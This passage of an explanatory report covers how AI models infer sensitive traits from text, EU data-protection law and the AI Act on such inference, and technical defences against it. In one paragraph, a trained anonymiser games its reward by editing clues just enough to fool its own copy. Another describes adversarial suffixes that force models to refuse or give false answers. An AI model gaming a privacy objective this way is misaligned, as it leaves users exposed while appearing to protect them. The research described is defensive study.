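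Companies can ask their own users for consent, perhaps on a screen explaining that messages may reveal health, religion or sexual orientation. The ICO requires explicit consent to be a clear statement, to specify the nature of the data and to be separate from any other consent. A company that cannot predict what its model will infer could list every category in Article 9, but that would not be very specific. Consent must also be freely given, and Grindr's failed because it was compulsory. A chatbot can't reword an email without reading it, so a company has a fair case for requiring consent to that processing, but a poor one for requiring consent to training.

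When a user withdraws consent, a company can delete a stored message, but removing its influence from a trained model is far harder. The user also cannot consent for other people. Someone who asks a chatbot how to support a brother with schizophrenia, for example, has supplied health data about the brother.

The exception for data that people have manifestly made public looks more useful for text from the web, though much sensitive text about people was written by somebody else. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force reported in 2024 that public availability is not enough, and that the person must have intended, by a clear affirmative act, to make the data public. It accepted that a developer can hardly check this item by item at scale, and suggested filtering during and immediately after collection.

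The exception also covers only what the person published. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, 2024), the campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to gather and analyse other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. A developer that infers someone's religion from a hundred public posts about food has a weaker claim to the exception than Meta had.

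Developers can also point to a case about search engines, *GC and Others v CNIL* (C-136/17, 2019). Four people had asked Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive data about them. Google could not have checked every page on the web before indexing it. The Court held that the Article 9 ban applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to examine a link when the person concerned asks it to.

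A developer training on billions of pages would like the same treatment, and one court has partly granted it. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It reasoned from the search-engine case that, for sensitive data about people other than the poster, the ban takes effect once the person affected asks for removal. The ruling came in urgent proceedings and does not bind courts elsewhere.

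The comparison is weak in several ways. A search engine directs readers to a page somebody else published, while a developer copies the page to build a product. A person who objects to a search result can identify the link and Google can remove it, but people usually don't know whether their data were in a training set, and the developer may be unable to remove the data from the model. The Court was also protecting the public's access to information, which a link serves more directly than a training set does. The case doesn't help with the message about lunch, since the company received it from its own user.

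The exceptions for substantial public interest and for research depend on a specific EU or national law, and the healthcare exception mainly covers professionals bound by secrecy. A general-purpose chatbot rarely qualifies for any of them.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

EU legislators can rewrite Article 9, and in late 2025 the European Commission nearly asked them to choose one side of Solove's dilemma. The Commission was preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws including the GDPR. An internal draft leaked in November, and noyb's *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) sets it beside the current law. The draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that *directly* reveal a trait of a specific person. That would have excluded the message about lunch and probably also the name of a man's husband, which would have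 undone the ruling in *OT*.

The Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published on 19 November 2025. The proposal left the definition of special category data unchanged and added an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets or models despite a developer's efforts to keep them out. A separate provision, Article 88c, would have confirmed that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, but it concerns the ordinary legal basis under Article 6, so it would not lift the Article 9 ban.

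In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor asked for a clearer statement of what the exception covers, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Latvia objected that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's neutrality between technologies, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that the AI provisions create legal uncertainty that large companies can bear but small European ones cannot.

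The Council, which represents the member states, spelled out the conditions in a draft of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under its recital 33, the exception would cover only "incidental and residual" sensitive data that the developer neither intended to process nor needed. The developer would have to:

- take measures to avoid such data, for example by filtering at the collection stage;
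- remove them from the data or the model once it identifies them;
- where removal is impossible or manifestly disproportionate, stop the model from using them to produce outputs and from disclosing them.

The recital also states that the exception should not cover sensitive data that people give to an AI system while using it. If the final law keeps that limit, the exception might help a developer that found the message about lunch in text scraped from a forum, but it would not help the company whose user typed the message into its AI system.

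A filter can easily find "I am a Muslim", but it is unresolved whether data that only imply a religion also count. If they do, a thorough filter would delete a large share of ordinary writing. The draft eases this burden by requiring developers to remove only what they identify, which gives them little reason to look hard for indirect clues.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the ambassadors' committee took the June draft off the agenda without approving it. Article 88c had meanwhile been reduced to a recital. In the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), an industry group complained about this change but welcomed the exception for residual sensitive data. Tar (2026) reports in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* that a compromise of 3 September restored Article 88c.

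The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the position keeps the exception narrow. Training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that finds sensitive data must delete them or, where that is technically impossible, keep them out of outputs and away from third parties. The legitimate-interest provision is now Article 88bis.

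noyb's *AI* (2026) calls Article 88bis "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any processing lawful so long as it happens in the context of AI. Cornelißen reads it more mildly, since companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. noyb is on firmer ground when it says that the safeguards the Council added, such as the right to object, already apply without the new article. It also lists Germany among the supporters, whereas Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the position, with Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported objections were mostly about trade secrets and cookies.

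The Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data but add an article that treats pseudonymised data as non-personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. Article 9 would then not apply to a developer that buys chat histories without names, as long as it could not identify anyone. Attribute inference makes that condition harder to meet, because each trait a model infers from a history narrows down whose it is.

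None of this is law yet. *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026) reports that Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, which largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political groups were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can it start negotiating with the Council. Until they agree, *OT* and the cases that followed it govern the message about lunch, with no special exception for AI.

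### A ban on guessing from bodies

The EU has banned the inference itself in one area. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A commercial version of Wang and Kosinski's model for inferring sexual orientation would be illegal however accurate it was.

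Unlike Article 9, the ban covers biometric data even when the purpose is not to identify anyone. Using a camera to guess the religion of passers-by without identifying them can therefore break the Act.

The list of traits is shorter than Article 9's, with no mention of health, and it also leaves out sex and age. The Act does not stop developers from labelling or filtering biometric datasets that they acquired lawfully, and it separately lets some of them process special category data to test for bias. Above all, the ban depends on the type of input. It does not cover guesses based on what people write, such as the message about lunch, even though a model may infer the writer's religion more reliably from those two sentences than from a photograph.

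It is less clear how the Act applies to voice messages and selfies, which general-purpose chatbots now accept. The Act defines a biometric categorisation system by its purpose of assigning people to categories. A company could argue that its chatbot has no such purpose, even if it will guess a stranger's ethnicity from a photograph when a user asks. No court has ruled on that argument. The same definition probably excludes a diagnostic model for pneumonia that also encodes a patient's race, because its purpose is to detect the disease.

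## Ways to block the inference, and what they cost

The AI Act blocks some inferences by banning the systems that make them. Most other defences are technical and change the text before a model reads it, the model's internal activity, or the decisions that follow.

### Rewriting the text

Wang and colleagues surveyed 240 people, who often failed to notice which trait a short text exposed. The researchers then told them the trait and asked them to rewrite the text so that a language model could no longer infer it. When a model tried again, the rewrites blocked the inference in 27.6% of cases. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded in 50%. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from chatbot prompts, found something to change in 78% of the texts. Among those, replacing details with placeholders blocked the inference in 24% of cases, and replacing them with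 more general words blocked it in 12%.

One writer's ghost story about the Munich Residenz revealed their city. ChatGPT changed the Residenz to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, so the city could still be inferred. A participant instead wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, which was vague enough to hide the city.

Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Paraphrasing was the most common but blocked the inference in only 37% of the rewrites that used it. Deleting the clue worked in 63%, making it more general in 67%, and adding ambiguity in 71%, though only 14 rewrites used ambiguity. The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these rates overstate how often rewrites work in general and are useful mainly for comparing strategies. Participants also had an easier task than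 real users, because they knew which trait to hide and had to hide only one.

Language models can do the rewriting more thoroughly. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which one copy of a model guesses the writer's traits and explains which clues it used, a second copy edits those clues, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested it on 426 of the Reddit profiles from their earlier study, using GPT-4 in both roles and then to guess traits from the final text.

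| Version of the text | Traits GPT-4 guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| After Microsoft's Azure tool masked names, places and similar details | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

Fifty people rated how well rewritten comments kept their meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.79 after one round of rewriting and 0.67 after three. Texts that Azure had masked averaged 0.47.

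Broad traits were the hardest to hide. After three rounds of anonymisation, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46%. Some guesses relied on the topic alone. Staab and colleagues describe posts about lipstick from which the anonymiser had removed every direct sign that the writer was a woman, and GPT-4 still guessed correctly. Preventing that guess would require the writer to avoid the topic. Staab and colleagues also warn that a more capable model may infer traits that GPT-4 cannot, and public posts will still be available to it.

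Using an online anonymiser means sending the private text to another company. A small model on the user's own device avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the two-role method tends to ruin the text when small models run it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to anonymise text, rewarding it for rewrites that kept the meaning and left a frozen copy of the model unable to make a confident guess. They had to penalise wrong guesses as well as right ones, because when they penalised only right ones, the model learned to change a clue just enough to mislead its copy, and a stronger attacker could still guess correctly.

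They tested the result on SynthPAI's invented comments and on a harder set that conveyed traits only through context. The attacker was GLM-5, a much larger model.

| Trait | Ordinary set, before | After | Hard set, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight traits | 62% | 20% | 78% | 33% |
| Age | 76% | 30% | 91% | 53% |
| Sex | 88% | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Marital status | 64% | 18% | 91% | 53% |
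| Income | 56% | 54% | 52% | 46% |
| Location | 47% | 5% | 89% | 21% |
| Occupation | 58% | 8% | 62% | 12% |

These settings are the most private, but the rewrites lose much of the original meaning. GLM-5 rated how well they preserved it at 0.42 on the ordinary set and 0.36 on the hard one, where 1 means unchanged. A milder setting scored 0.61 on the ordinary set and left 26% of traits inferable.

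On the hard set, the anonymiser was much better at hiding where people lived and worked than at hiding protected characteristics. The 50% figure for sex is hard to interpret because random guessing would also achieve it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained only on SynthPAI's eight traits, so the results don't cover health or politics.

Sometimes the clue is part of what the writer needs to say, and even a better model couldn't remove it by rewriting the message. In the email about the team lunch, an anonymiser could make "Friday between one and two" vaguer, but it could not remove the mentions of pork and alcohol without losing the request.

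*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines careful rewriting with a string of characters added to the end of the text. A search program changes the string at random until a model asked to profile the writer starts its reply with "I" and then a word of refusal. Together the two defences cut open models' accuracy at inferring traits from about 50% to below 5%. But the search needs the model's word probabilities, which makers of closed models often withhold, and an attacker who notices the string can delete it. Some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, tend to answer anyway. For those, the researchers tuned the string to produce a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman, which hides the truth but puts a false guess on her record.

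### Erasing the trait inside the model

A developer who controls the model can try to remove the trait from its internal activity. The best-understood way is linear concept erasure. Write *h* for the list of numbers that makes up the activity and *z* for the trait, coded 0 or 1. The condition is

Cov(*hᵢ*, *z*) = 0 for every unit *i*,

which holds exactly when the average activity is the same in both groups. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe then does no better than one that gives everybody the same score, under any of the usual (convex) measures of error. It also gives the smallest linear edit that meets the condition:

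*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − average *h*).

Here *W* rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, *P* picks out the direction associated with the trait, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a trait with two values, the edit removes one dimension out of hundreds or thousands.

The LEACE paper tested erasing information about sex from the internal activity of BERT, an older language model, as it read short biographies. A simple classifier used that activity to predict each person's profession. After the erasure, its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession it got right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier to the altered activity raised the gap to 0.158.

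A trait can survive LEACE. Suppose half of a group are women, 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. One unit is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and another records sex. The first unit averages 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men, so LEACE lowers it by 0.3 for each woman and raises it by 0.3 for each man. Both averages are now 0.5, and the second unit has the same value for everyone. But the first unit is now 0.7 or −0.3 for women and 1.3 or 0.3 for men, so its value still reveals each person's sex.

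| | Nurse | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Man | 1.3 | 0.3 |

A linear probe trained on these readings would learn nothing about sex. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their sex from the unit's reading, and a nonlinear probe can do so without knowing the occupation, because all four readings differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) proves that the first problem is general. If the trait is related to the information a model needs for its task, an erased version that keeps some of that information must still reveal something about the trait to anyone who also has that information. The guarantee against linear probes also covers only the data used to fit the eraser, so small traces can remain in new data.

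Nonlinear classifiers do recover traits in practice, as they did with the chest X-ray models. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier erasers, including some nonlinear ones, by running several nonlinear classifiers on their output. Even after the best of these erasers, the classifiers identified sex or race 8 to 14 percentage points more often than chance.

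Their own method trains a series of small networks, each of which reduces a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear links. It brought their attackers' accuracy at recovering the trait down to about chance. How much accuracy the model lost on its task depended on how closely it had tied the trait to that task. In tweets, erasing race reduced accuracy at judging sentiment only a little if the method could use the sentiment labels. The loss grew when the researchers skewed the sample so that most of the happy tweets were in African American English and most of the sad ones were not. With a more capable model than BERT, they could erase sex from the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy at predicting professions.

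An edit that holds attackers to chance accuracy in one laboratory may still fail against other attackers. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that protection against one kind of nonlinear predictor did not carry over to others. The LEACE researchers suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear predictor while leaving the rest of the model's internal activity usable.

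A language model's later layers are nonlinear, so if a developer erases religion at layer 10, layer 11 may rebuild it from what is left. *LEACE* therefore proposes erasing the trait at every layer, fitting each eraser to activity that the earlier ones have already changed. *LEACE* tested this only on parts of speech, such as noun and verb. Erasing them raised a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's average error at predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions made no difference. Predicting text depends far more on grammar than on a user's religion, so erasing religion should do less damage. But a chatbot that could not represent religion at all would also be bad at answering questions about it.

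### Refusing to name the trait

Developers can instead train a model to refuse requests such as "What religion is this writer?" by rewarding it for declining until it does so reliably. Because the reward depends only on the reply, this training doesn't push the model to remove its guess about the writer's religion from its internal activity, or to stop using that guess when it answers other questions.

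Llama's behaviour in the 2025 experiment by Neplenbroek and colleagues fits that account. It almost never named a user's race when asked, but it set a story in the culture it guessed the user came from.

Refusal stops the crudest misuse, in which a stranger pastes in someone's posts and asks who wrote them, but not consistently. Yan and colleagues note that such requests look harmless and usually get past the safety training of current models, though some models, such as GPT-5, tend to decline. Refusals also make models harder for outsiders to assess.

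### Changing the decisions

A company can let the model make the inference and correct the results. In the hiring example, the model's top 200 applicants included 120 men and 80 women, from 500 of each. To select men and women at equal rates, the company would interview the top 100 of each, replacing 20 men with 20 women. Suppose the model gives those men a 50% chance of doing well and those women 46%. The company would then expect 0.8 fewer good candidates among the 200 it interviews. If the managers' ratings used to train the model led it to underestimate those women's chances by 4 percentage points, there would be no loss.

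Another common rule requires equal selection rates among qualified people, so that men and women who would do well in a job have the same chance of an interview. The two rules can conflict. If a lender could foresee every default, and 10% of group A and 20% of group B would default, it would approve everyone who would repay, which is 90% of A and 80% of B. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't.

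Outcome rules may even strengthen the inference. An employer that cannot lawfully use sex to rank applicants might train a model that isn't given their sex to produce equal selection rates for men and women. The model can meet that target only by rewarding inputs that correlate with being a woman. It might give more points for netball, which would help men who play netball but not women who play rugby.

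**Cutting out the proxy.** Datta and colleagues, whose search finds hidden proxies inside a program, also wrote a procedure to remove them. It takes apart a simple model, such as a decision tree, and scores each piece in two ways. Association with the trait runs from 0 to 1:

association = 1 − [H(piece | trait) + H(trait | piece)] ÷ H(piece, trait),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Influence is the chance that the output changes when the piece's result for one person is swapped for its result for another person picked at random. If a piece scores high on both and a human judge finds no excuse for it, the procedure replaces something in or near it with a constant, choosing the replacement that costs the least accuracy.

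Researchers tried one repair on a decision tree that predicted income from US census data without being given sex. The tree's first test used a person's relationship to the head of the household, where "husband" and "wife" reveal sex. The repair kept that test but replaced a later one, on education, with a constant, so that the relationship had much less effect on the prediction.

Deleting an input that acts as a proxy can fail to block the inference. The companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), looked for proxies for marital status in the same data. When the researchers dropped the relationship field and retrained the model, the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy.

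To measure the cost of a repair, they planted a proxy for alcohol use in a tree that predicted pupils' grades, then removed it. The share of predictions that stayed the same fell in a straight line as the planted proxy's influence grew. Weak proxies were therefore cheap to remove and strong ones expensive. (The comparison was with the original tree's predictions, not with the pupils' real grades.)

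The procedure examines one piece of a program at a time. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong influence. Models usually infer traits from such combinations. Datta and colleagues also left deep neural networks to future work.

### Testing for bias requires the trait

Most of these methods require data on people's traits. An eraser needs labelled examples, and applying an outcome rule means knowing who is in which group. A company that has never recorded its customers' religion can't tell whether its model treats Muslims worse.

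American lenders face this problem by law, because Regulation B generally forbids them from asking applicants about race, with mortgages as the main exception. Auditors of other loans estimate it instead. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from census figures on the racial make-up of each surname and updates them with the applicant's neighbourhood:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races.

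Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, leaving other groups aside. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 40,000 Black Americans and one in 400,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 ÷ 40,000 = 0.0000100 for Black and 0.6 ÷ 400,000 = 0.0000015 for White, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 0.0000100 ÷ 0.0000115, or about 87%. The CFPB used this method in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally, which agreed to pay $98 million.

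The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each race, which is only roughly true. It also does badly with people who live among another group. In an area that is home to one in 400,000 Black Americans and one in 160,000 White Americans, it gives a Black applicant with the same surname a 21% chance of being Black. It also makes errors with people who take a spouse's surname and people whose surname is too rare for the census list. In the racially balanced test on American voter records, this method was wrong for nearly a third of people, about twice as often as the best language model.

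Assigning applicants to the wrong racial group can make a gap in approval rates look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose a lender approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, and a fifth of the people in each of the auditor's two groups belong in the other. If those errors are unrelated to approval, the auditor will measure rates of 64% and 76%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

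Now suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants from one district and 80% from everywhere else, regardless of race, and that half the Black applicants and a tenth of the White ones live in that district. The real approval rates are 70% for Black applicants and 78% for White applicants, a gap of 8 points. An auditor who used only addresses and counted everyone in the district as Black and everyone else as White would report a gap of 20 points. Using surnames as well reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

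In Europe, estimating someone's ethnic origin this way would need an exception to the Article 9 ban. The AI Act used to provide an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Mondaq, when the Commission proposed widening this exception, the EU's data protection bodies supported the aim of making the Act workable but warned against lowering protection.

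Since July 2026, the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* has let companies that develop or use any AI system, and providers of AI models, process special category data to detect and correct bias. For everyone except the providers of high-risk systems, the bias must be likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A company that relies on the permission must:

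- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- limit re-use of the data and apply state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation;
- control and document who has access;
- keep the data from other parties;
- delete them once it has corrected the bias, or when their retention period ends if that comes first;
- record why it needed them.

A chatbot company could therefore ask volunteers for their religion and check whether its model advises them differently. The ban on access by other parties will cause problems where one company makes the model and another holds the records, as with Workday and its customers, and it may keep out independent auditors. Deleting the data makes it harder to repeat a test after the next update. The article also leaves open where the data should come from, including whether a company may infer its customers' traits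 when it lacks that data.

The article does not require companies to test, though providers of high-risk systems have separate duties to look for bias. Other companies can leave the permission unused if they would rather not know how their models treat religious minorities.
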